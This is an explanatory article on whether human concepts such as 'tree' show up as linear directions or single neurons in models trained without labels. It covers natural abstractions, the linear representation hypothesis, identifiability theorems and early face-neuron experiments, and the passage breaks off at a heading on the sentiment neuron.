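# How reliably human concepts appear as directions in models trained without labels

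## The claim that concepts become directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into long lists of numbers, one per layer, and computes its output from them. The list at one layer for one input is the network's *activation* there. Many networks learn by predicting the next word of a text, or by filling in or reconstructing images, without anyone labelling which pictures show trees or which film reviews are favourable. This is *unsupervised learning*. Researchers still often find that one number in such a network's activation, or a fixed weighted sum of its numbers, is high when the input contains a tree and low when it does not.

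Interpretability researchers care about this claim because they want to read off what a network has computed. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, also hope to set a system's goal by pointing to a concept already inside it instead of writing out a definition.

### Trees in a simulation and trees in a network

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates the puzzle with a computer model that tracks every molecule in a forest. The model predicts anything anyone could observe about the trees, so in one sense it contains everything about them, but no part of it is labeled "tree". Someone who wanted to count the trees, or have a machine plant more, would still need a rule that takes the positions of the molecules and returns the trees, which the model's predictive power doesn't supply. Wentworth calls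 that rule the *embedding* of trees in the model, and uses "pointing to" a concept to mean specifying its embedding.

Wentworth observed that whole classes of neural networks that learn to predict have a very short rule for "tree". The rule is to read one neuron, one channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter all over an image), or one direction in the space of a few neurons. This happens across a fair variety of architectures and datasets, so the cause can't be a quirk of a single design. He treated the observation as established and gave no count of how many concepts behave this way or how often a search fails. He also extended the argument to human values, with about 70% confidence, and that extension is why the matter interests people who work on safety.

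His explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*. Most facts about a tree make no difference to anything far away because noise wipes them out. For example, the motion of air molecules between a trunk and an observer erases all information about where the molecules in the trunk were. A natural abstraction is a summary that keeps what remains relevant at a distance and doesn't depend much on which distance one picks. The forest simulation doesn't need such a summary because it carries all the detail forward at every step. A real network has far too little capacity for that, so training it to predict well favours summaries.

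In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) Wentworth split the idea into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the ones that people use in everyday thought and language.
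- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds and learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical questions. To test them, Wentworth proposed running detailed simulations, computing which information reaches distant parts of the simulation, and checking whether there is little of it and whether people recognise it. For convergence, he hoped for theorems, as well as experiments that train a learner in a simulated world with known abstractions and then look for those abstractions inside the learner.

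The mathematics so far is mostly about the world and less about learners. John Wentworth described his "telephone theorem" in a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. If things interact only with their neighbours, the only information that stays relevant over long distances is information that passes along almost perfectly at every step. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out a proof in *Natural Abstractions*. But Wentworth said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would pick up such information. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) came closer in *Natural Latents*, which gives necessary and sufficient conditions to guarantee that one agent's concepts translate into another's. Roughly, the concept must account for how several observed parts of the world depend on each other, and it must be possible to recover the concept from more than one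 of those parts. Which everyday concepts meet these conditions is an empirical question.

Wentworth's evidence for convergence itself is informal. A small child learns what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible rules for sorting million-bit images into apples and everything else, and eliminating all but one would take about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled images, so the child must start with a very short list of candidate concepts. That seems right, but children all have the same kind of brain, and Chan and colleagues consider similarity between human minds only weak evidence about minds in general.

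They also point out that the argument needs the useful abstractions to form a roughly discrete set, with gaps between them. A learner could track a gear's speed and its temperature separately, or it could track any of infinitely many mixtures of the two. Without gaps, two learners might form similar "tree" concepts that still classify hedges differently.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes the weaker claim that learners converge on similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar body shapes. This convergence may fail when the architecture or the training objective changes. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can switch the label to "toaster". When researchers train a classifier on several resolutions at the same time, the changes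 that still fool it are mostly ones that people can recognise too, such as an elephant turned green and given spikes to make it a dinosaur. Natural and convergent abstractions would look the same on ordinary photographs, so most reports of a clear "tree" direction fit either view.

### Neurons, directions and scores

An activation of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions. Each coordinate is a *neuron*, or unit. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space. An input's *score* on a direction is the dot product of its activation with the direction, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Reading a single neuron is the special case where the direction has a 1 in that neuron's place and 0 everywhere else.

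Here is an invented layer with two neurons, and its activations for six pictures.

| Picture | Tree? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score on (0.6, 0.8) | Score on (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | yes | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Pine | yes | 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Young birch | yes | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Car | no | 3 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| House | no | −1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Lamp post | no | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

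*AUROC* is a common measure of how well a score picks out a concept. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. There are nine ways to pair a tree with a non-tree here. Neuron 1 ranks seven of them correctly (0.78) and neuron 2 ranks five (0.56). The direction (0.6, 0.8) ranks eight correctly (0.89), missing the pair where the lamp post scores above the birch, and (0.8, 0.6) ranks all nine correctly.

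*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The two directions in the table have a cosine of 0.96, so they are nearly the same by this measure, yet they rank a lamp post and a young birch in opposite orders of tree-likeness. A low cosine can also be misleading, because two random vectors in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 in size. A cosine of 0.3 there is far above chance, even though the vectors are about 73 degrees apart.

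### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, give a precise form of it. Take pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in the concept, such as a clean kitchen and the same kitchen dirty, and write $f$ for the map from inputs to activations. The concept has a direction $v$ if, for every such pair,

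$$f(x') - f(x) = \alpha v,$$

where the size of the step, $\alpha$, may vary from pair to pair but $v$ may not. This asks for more than a flat boundary with clean rooms on one side and dirty rooms on the other. Such a boundary can exist even though kitchens and carpets cross it in quite different directions.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the claim, that all the features networks use are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, because language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version can't be refuted, because its defenders can always reply that any concept that isn't a direction wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model,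 the layer, the concept and the data. The data can matter a great deal. GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies (king is to queen as man is to what?) but below 30% on a larger one. In two language models, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which texts often mention together, but none between companies and their chief executives, which texts mention together less often.

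A direction that an observer can read may also not be one that the network uses. A *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled concept, shows only that the concept is readable. To show that the network uses the direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and check whether the output changes to match. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include this causal test in their definition of a feature, and they conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

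If concepts were directions at right angles to each other, a layer could hold no more of them than it has neurons. *Superposition* means storing more concepts than that by letting their directions overlap. For example, two neurons can store three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the rule "present if the score is above zero" gives the right answer for all three. When the first two are present, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The rule still gives the right answers, though the positive scores are lower. When all three are present, the sum is (0, 0), and the information about which concepts are present is lost. Superposition works as long as few concepts occur together.

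Superposition works much better in high dimensions, where many more directions can be almost at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover them. Superposition makes single neurons *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, as both neurons do in the example. But the presence of polysemantic neurons doesn't prove superposition. According to Barez and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

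### Four questions

People often run together four questions about a concept and a model.

1. Is the information there, in the sense that someone with unlimited effort could compute it from the activation?
2. Is there one direction whose score tracks the concept?
3. Can anyone find that direction, and do the data determine it uniquely?
4. Does the line between high and low scores fall where people draw the line around the concept?

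A yes to one of these doesn't imply a yes to the next. The forest simulation contains the information about trees but has no direction for them. Lee and colleagues describe a real case, a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Colour follows from ownership and whose turn it is, so the network did contain the information about colour, but the good direction was for ownership, which was not the concept the researchers had first tried.

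The question about finding has two parts because "identifiable" has two senses. When Wentworth writes that trees have "simple, identifiable embeddings", he means that somebody can find them with a simple search or a few labelled examples. *Findable* is a clearer word for that. In statistics, a factor is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as order and scale. In the table of pictures, a search could easily return (0.6, 0.8) one day and (0.8, 0.6) the next, so a tree direction is findable, but the six pictures don't determine a unique one. Conversely, the data might uniquely determine a factor that nobody has a word for.

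*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem that is an example of the strict sense. If several next-word predictors assign exactly the same probabilities as one another to every text, then under certain conditions a linear property of this kind holds in all of them or in none. The property therefore can't be an accident of which of these models is examined, but the theorem doesn't show whether the property holds at all, or whether it matches any human concept.

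Uniqueness also depends on which differences between representations are ignored. Two networks can give identical outputs even if one's activations are a rotated or stretched copy of the other's, as long as the next layer's weights undo the change. Rotation can spread a concept from one neuron over many, and stretching changes the cosines between directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Whether individual neurons are meaningful units also depends on the layer. They are in layers where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but in the residual stream, the running total that a language model's layers read from and add to, nothing distinguishes the neurons from other directions.

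### How unsupervised the usual models are

"Trained without labels" covers models that receive very different amounts of human help.

| Kind of model | What it learns from | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators without captions or class labels | Photographs, which it learns to imitate | The choice of photographs |
| DINO-type models | Altered copies of one photograph, for which it learns to give matching outputs | The choice of photographs and of alterations that leave the content the same |
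| Masked-image models | Photographs with hidden patches to fill in | The choice of photographs |
| Next-word predictors | Text | The text, in which people have already sorted the world into words |
| CLIP and its relatives | Photographs paired with captions | A description of each picture |
| Image classifiers | Photographs, each with a category | The list of categories and every label |
| Chat models | Text, then human feedback on answers | The text, and judgments of which answers are good |

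How much supervision a model received hardly matters to someone who only wants a direction they can use, but it matters a lot for the convergence claim. A tree direction in a masked-image model is real evidence for that claim, since nobody gave the model the category, while one in a classifier trained with a "tree" label is almost none. Next-word predictors fall in between, because "tree" is one of the words they learn to predict. Much of the best-known evidence comes from more supervised models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), for example, found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the finished chat version of Claude 3 Sonnet, although it notes that the method also works on the version before fine-tuning. For a direction representing flattery or deception, it would be important to know whether it was there before the model was trained on human feedback.

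Even photographs are not an unfiltered record of nature, because people choose what to photograph and from where. *An Ontology of Representations: Limits of Universality* objects that models converge on the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories. This is a fair objection to the broader claims about convergence. It weakens the narrower claim about trees less, because trees are human-scale objects.

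Training on images alone sometimes produces more consistent concept directions than training with labels or captions. Sonthalia and colleagues computed the direction from "two" to "three" in pictures of dots and compared it with the same change in pictures of spheres. The average cosine was 0.05 for a supervised classifier, 0.12 for DINOv3, 0.30 for a masked-image model, and 0.29 for CLIP and 0.54 for SigLIP, which both learn from captions. The classifier may have done worst because the usual category labels, unlike many captions, don't contain number words. For the change from clean to dirty, compared between kitchens and other rooms, the masked-image model reached 0.57 without any text in its training, against 0.25 for CLIP and 0.28 for SigLIP.

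## What unsupervised learning can recover in theory

Suppose a few hidden factors, such as the height and greenness of the trees, produce all the photographs in a collection. A learner that sees only the photographs can't in general recover those factors, even with unlimited data. Every positive result in this area adds an assumption, so it applies to real images and text only if they satisfy that assumption.

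### Why data alone don't fix the axes

Let height $h$ and greenness $g$ be independent, and let each follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two mixtures of them:

$$a = \frac{h+g}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{g-h}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This is a 45-degree rotation. Each mixture again follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $g$ and $h$, which is 0, and for Gaussian mixtures like these, zero covariance means independence. So $a$ and $b$ have the same statistics as $h$ and $g$. For any process that turns $h$ and $g$ into photographs, there is a second process that starts from $a$ and $b$, rotates them back and then does the same thing. Both processes produce the same photographs equally often, so no number of photographs can show which pair is the real one. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues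 (2019) use this argument to introduce the problem in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, and they prove that it affects every model whose factors have a single fixed distribution, Gaussian or not.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that factors can be identified if they don't follow a bell curve and each observed number is a weighted sum of them. For example, if $h$ and $g$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the pairs fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. In a diamond, an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero, so the coordinates are no longer independent and the rotation can be detected. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) relies on this.

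The pixels of a photograph are nonlinear functions of factors such as a tree's height and greenness. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing limits the functions that mix the factors, there are always infinitely many sets of independent factors that could explain the same data. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the key step, which is to construct, from any two variables, a function of both that is independent of the first. With people's height and weight, one such function is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, so the two could be the true factors. But so could weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight. If independence is the only test, any measured variable can count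 as a factor.

A representation is *disentangled* if each of its numbers tracks one factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that data alone can't guarantee a disentangled representation. For any two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible maps make every output depend on every factor but leave the joint distribution unchanged. For the evenly spread factors in the square, one such map converts each factor to the bell-curve value at the same percentile, rotates the points by 45 degrees, and converts back to percentiles. It moves a tree at the 90th percentile for height and the 50th for greenness to about the 82nd percentile on one new coordinate and the 18th on the other, and the points still fill the square evenly. So if a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation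 of some data, the same data could equally have come from factors that this representation mixes completely.

This is a serious problem for neurons, but less clearly one for directions. After the plain rotation, height is no longer a coordinate, but it is still a direction, since $h = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Someone with a few labelled photographs could find that direction, even though the unlabelled data can't identify it. A map that rotates each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre also leaves the Gaussian cloud looking the same, but afterwards no direction tracks height. The data can't rule out this map either. Only a preference in the learner for simpler maps could, and the theorem leaves open whether real learners have a suitable one.

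Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple images, such as flat shapes and models of cars, for which they knew the true factors. The networks were *variational autoencoders*, which compress each image to a few numbers (ten here) and rebuild the image from them. The researchers compared six methods that push the ten numbers towards independence, at six strengths each, with 50 random seeds for every combination. The seed sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the seed explained the rest.

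Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise the good runs without labels, so rerunning the training is not an easy fix. Quantities computed without labels, such as the error in rebuilding the images, had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings that had worked best on a different set of images, by a different measure of disentanglement, did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time. The theorem applies to networks of any size, but the percentages probably don't carry over to large models, because the experiments used small networks and toy images.

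### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

One remedy is to record extra information, such as the time or place of each photograph. Suppose that in some forests the variance of height is 4 while the variance of greenness stays at 1. In those forests, the covariance of the mixtures $a$ and $b$ is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they aren't independent, whereas height and greenness still are. The rotation can therefore be detected by comparing forests. If only the average height differed between forests, the covariance would stay at 0 and the comparison wouldn't reveal the rotation.

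Khemakhem and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Write $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the factors and $u$ for the context. The factors must be independent within each context,

$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid u),$$

with each $p(z_i \mid u)$ from a standard family of distributions. Different settings of the factors must give different data, apart from noise. The contexts must also vary enough. If each factor's distribution has $k$ parameters that change with context, the theorem needs $nk+1$ contexts that change them in sufficiently different ways, so ten factors with changing means and variances need 21. A model that then fits the data perfectly recovers the factors, usually up to their order and a change of scale for each. The main exception is the case from the example, in which the factors are Gaussian and only their means change. There the factors come back mixed by a linear map,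 which would still leave each of them as a direction.

In simulations with five factors and 40 contexts, the method's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while ordinary variational autoencoders failed. But the simulated data were designed to meet the method's assumptions. *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out that the guarantee also requires an infinitely flexible network, infinite data and a training run that finds the best possible fit.

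*Sparsity*, the absence of most factors from most inputs, is another remedy. Suppose the factors are "contains a tree" and "contains a car", and few photographs contain both. Most photographs then have codes like (3, 0) or (0, 2). A 45-degree rotation makes both numbers in each of these codes non-zero, so a penalty on non-zero numbers favours the original axes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* states that, in general, a sparsity penalty leaves only the freedom to reorder the factors and flip their signs.

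Sparsity in this form can only undo linear mixing, so something else has to make the representation linear. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that training a network to classify does this. If the overall map from factors to activations is invertible, and every factor matters for the task, the network recovers the factors up to a linear map. Sparse coding can then separate them, even if there are more factors than neurons, under the conditions of a uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries. An image classifier gets its categories from people, which weakens this result as support for unsupervised learning. Klindt and colleagues also acknowledge that assuming a true list of factors behind the data is controversial.

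Real data fit some of these assumptions much better than others.

| Assumption | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Factors are independent within a context | Doubtful: in any forest, taller trees have thicker trunks | Doubtful: topic, tone and vocabulary go together |
| Different factors give different data | Often false: a lorry can hide a tree completely | Often false: many sentences are ambiguous |
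| Contexts are numerous and varied | Plausible for video, or for photographs with a time and place, if training uses them | Plausible: the preceding text is a context, and it varies enormously |
| Data are continuous | Nearly true | False, and Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their proof for discrete data after finding an error |
| Few factors are present at once | Plausible for objects, but every photograph has a brightness and a viewpoint | Plausible for people and topics, less so for grammar and tone |

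None of these theorems guarantees a "tree" direction in a real image model, and the theorem about contexts doesn't cover text. It may still be roughly right for text, since simulations by Khemakhem and colleagues suggest that the factors can be recovered from discrete data too.

### Why next-word prediction might produce directions

The way language models predict the next token, which can be a word or part of a word, makes their linear structure easier to analyse. At its last step, a model has computed a vector $\lambda(x)$ from the text so far, $x$, and it stores a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$.

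In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) defined a concept direction using *counterfactual pairs*, which are pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The difference between the two word vectors must point the same way for every pair. A matching definition covers pairs of texts. They proved that the word version corresponds to what a linear probe measures, and the text version to the vector that one adds to steer the model.

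These two vectors can look quite different, because activations can be stretched here too. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model's probabilities stay the same if the text vectors compensate for a change to the word vectors. For example, suppose a concept's word vector and text vector are both (1, 1). Multiplying the first coordinate of all word vectors by 10 and dividing that of all text vectors by 10 changes the two to (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.2.

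Park and colleagues therefore replaced the ordinary dot product with a *causal inner product*. Under it, concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it is male or female, are at right angles, and a concept's word direction matches its text direction. On their poster, they report that they estimated this product from the covariance of the word vectors and found that differences within counterfactual pairs are more parallel to the concept's direction than differences between random words are. This supports the hypothesis, though comparison with random pairs is a weak test. The right angles are weaker evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found that the right angles reported in this line of work appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

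The definition also leaves out many concepts that people care about. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of words differs only in truthfulness. A single pair can also fit several concepts ("king" and "queen" are also different chess pieces). Being an animal has no natural opposite, so there is nothing to pair "dog" with. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the definition to concepts like this.

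But why would the differences line up at all? Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons. They model text with a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and male, whose values together determine the next word. The text so far settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. When one divides the probabilities of two words, everything except their own scores cancels:

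$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{king})-\gamma(\text{queen})\big).$$

Suppose that after every text that leaves the person's sex open, the log-odds of male against female are the same for rulers as for everyone else. Then each such text's vector $\lambda(x)$ has the same dot product with "king" minus "queen" as with "man" minus "woman". The two differences are therefore equal, apart from any component at right angles to all those text vectors.

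The supposition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, which in real text they aren't. "The nurse said that" and "The admiral said that" don't reveal the person's sex, but the odds of "she" coming next are very different. Jiang and colleagues accept that the condition is restrictive, and their other argument, about training, doesn't need it. Some texts reveal the person's sex, so the wrong word should have a probability of zero after them. Under the formula, that probability can approach zero only if the vectors keep growing. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights, then turns the difference between "king" and "queen" towards the direction that separates male from female texts by the widest margin. The same texts affect "man" and "woman", so the difference between those two words turns towards the same direction.

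The proof covers only a simplified part of the training problem, with either fixed text vectors or convenient starting values. In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the vector differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. In the language model LLaMA-2, differences for the same concept were more aligned than differences for unrelated concepts, but text and word directions matched less closely than in the simulations.

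The variety of the training texts matters here too. In an example with three concepts, a model trained on too few kinds of context gave the second concept a direction that changed with the value of the first concept but not the third. More kinds of context removed this dependence. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) instead proves that a next-word predictor's representations are identifiable up to a linear map, and derives concept directions and linear probes from that map.

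The model of Jiang and colleagues assumes that each word fixes the value of every concept, so it explains best why concepts that govern the choice of the next word, such as sex and language, are represented linearly. It gives much less reason to expect a direction for a concept like "this plan would please its owner", which rarely determines which word comes next.

### How a direction learned in one context comes to hold in another

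Theories like this one predict perfectly parallel differences after ideal training, and real networks seldom get there. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how parallel the differences do become, in a network simple enough to solve exactly. Their inputs vary in two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let $u_{\text{blue}}$ be the same difference for blue shapes. The *abstraction score* for shape is the cosine between them:

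$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means that shape has the same direction in both colours, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. Sonthalia and colleagues measured the same type of score, the cosine between directions in different kinds of picture.

The score predicts how well a probe transfers. Take a probe that tells squares from circles along $u_{\text{red}}$, and use it on blue shapes after moving its threshold to the midpoint between the two blue averages. If the scores of the blue shapes roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of errors is about

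$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Suppose that $\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert$ is four times $\sigma$. With $\alpha = 1$ the probe gets about 2% of the blue shapes wrong, with $\alpha = 0.5$ about 16%, and with $\alpha = 0$ half of them, which is guessing. A probe could thus be almost perfect on red shapes and useless on blue ones, even if another probe could separate the blue shapes easily.

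What stops the score from reaching 1 is an *interaction* between the concepts, meaning a part of the data that distinguishes red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. Let $\nu$ be the strength of this interaction relative to the strength of shape itself, with $\nu_x$ for the inputs and $\nu_y$ for the targets that the network learns to produce. After long training, a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions reaches

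$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

For example, with $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, the final score is 0.82, between the scores of the raw inputs (0.60) and the targets (0.92). More layers bring it closer to the targets' score, and with six hidden layers it would be 0.90.

The formula suggests that labels help. If shape and colour have separate, clean labels, the labels don't interact, so $\nu_y = 0$ and the final score is 1 for any inputs. Next-word prediction doesn't guarantee this, because its targets are words sampled from a distribution, and Yang and colleagues note that $\nu_y$ can be considerable in that case. A high score would then depend on how cleanly the inputs separate the concepts. The score also depends on how long the network has trained. It typically overshoots its final value during training, and with very small starting weights it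 can stay close to 1 for so long that it looks permanent.

Real networks contain nonlinear functions. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, applying either of two common nonlinear functions to a layer never raises a positive score and generally lowers it. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, even perfectly clean labels no longer guarantee a score of 1 if the interaction in the inputs is stronger than shape. To test this on large models, they removed the nonlinear function from the block just before the layer they were reading. In the image model DINOv3, the shape score rose or stayed the same at every layer. In the language model Gemma 4, the score rose for all 18 bilingual concepts tested (such as English–Spanish, with pairs like "man" and "hombre"). Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but the average gain in accuracy was only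 about one percentage point.

The exact solution applies to two concepts in symmetrically arranged data and assumes the network's last layer is always optimal. Small image networks that broke these assumptions still showed the effects of depth and starting weights that the theory predicts. This makes the general pattern believable, but we shouldn't expect the formula to give accurate values for a large model.

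### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell study when one learner's concepts must be computable from another's. They do not address how a network encodes a concept. A *latent* is any quantity that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that both learners observe. A latent is *natural* over $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it meets two conditions.

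- **Mediation.** Given the latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
- **Redundancy.** Either of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is enough on its own to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. It can be measured in any small region of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one region carry almost no further information about those in a distant one.

The main theorem is that if a latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and a latent $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common passes through $\Lambda$, and $\Lambda'$ contains only things that they have in common. The result survives small violations:

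$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, in bits, that remains once $\Lambda$ is known, and the two $\epsilon$ terms measure how far mediation and redundancy are from holding exactly.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. The winning side is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always shows which side won the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. So the bias must determine the winning side to within about 0.12 bits.

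Suppose that two learners make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. If the first learner's latent is natural, it can be translated, meaning that it is a function of the second learner's latent, whatever that is. Only natural latents are guaranteed to be translatable, because the second learner could use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as its latent, so the first learner's latent must be recoverable from either part alone. If both learners' latents are natural, each determines the other. These results hold regardless of how either learner works inside.

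The theorem is much less informative about human concepts. Natural latents don't always exist, and an everyday concept can easily fail one of the conditions. For example, an expert could name a tree's species from either a leaf or a piece of its bark, so species is redundant. But the leaf and the bark also share the tree's age and health, so species alone fails mediation. Wentworth and Lorell leave open which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. The theorem also doesn't imply that a natural latent is represented as a direction. A function of the second learner's latent can be very complicated, so a network could contain a natural latent that no linear probe would find. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to form natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, but they haven't proved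 that any particular kind of training produces one.

The bound is also an average, so it doesn't show where the errors are. In the coin example, most of the 0.058 bits comes from coins that are almost fair, for which the winner of one batch is nearly random. The equivalent for "tree" would be borderline cases such as large shrubs, bonsai and saplings. Two learners could satisfy a tight bound and still disagree about many of these.

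## Single neurons that respond to one concept

A neuron that tracks a concept on its own is the strictest case of a concept direction, because the direction must line up with one of the network's axes. Researchers have reported such neurons since 2011, first for faces and cats, and later for sentiment, trees and particular celebrities. The theorems above give little reason to expect them from unlabelled data, since rotating the axes can leave the statistics of the data unchanged.

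### Faces and cats

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to reconstruct one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, with a penalty that favoured few active units. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The frames had no labels showing which contained faces. A standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 patches sampled from the frames.

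Le and colleagues looked for a face neuron by showing the trained network 37,000 new pictures, 13,026 of faces and the rest of other objects. They used *single-unit classification*, which meant trying 20 cut-offs between each neuron's lowest and highest activation and recording how accurately the best one separated faces from everything else. The best neuron reached 81.7% accuracy. Answering "not a face" every time gives 64.8%, so the neuron made about half as many errors, though it still got roughly 6,800 pictures wrong. The best neurons for human bodies and cat faces reached 76.7% and 74.8%.

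The neuron and the cut-off were chosen on the same pictures used to report the neuron's accuracy, which makes the result look better than it is. But the effect seems small. The same search in an untrained copy of the network found a neuron with 67.0% accuracy, so picking the best of many neurons probably explains only about two of the 17 points by which the trained neuron beat the baseline. The best of 100,000 image patches used as simple templates reached 74.0%.

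Le and colleagues also removed every frame in which the detector found a face and trained the network again. The best neuron then reached only 72.5% accuracy, which is good evidence that the original one had learned from the faces. A little of the original neuron's accuracy may still have come from responding to the style of the photographs, because all the test faces came from one collection and all the other objects from a different one.

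### The sentiment neuron

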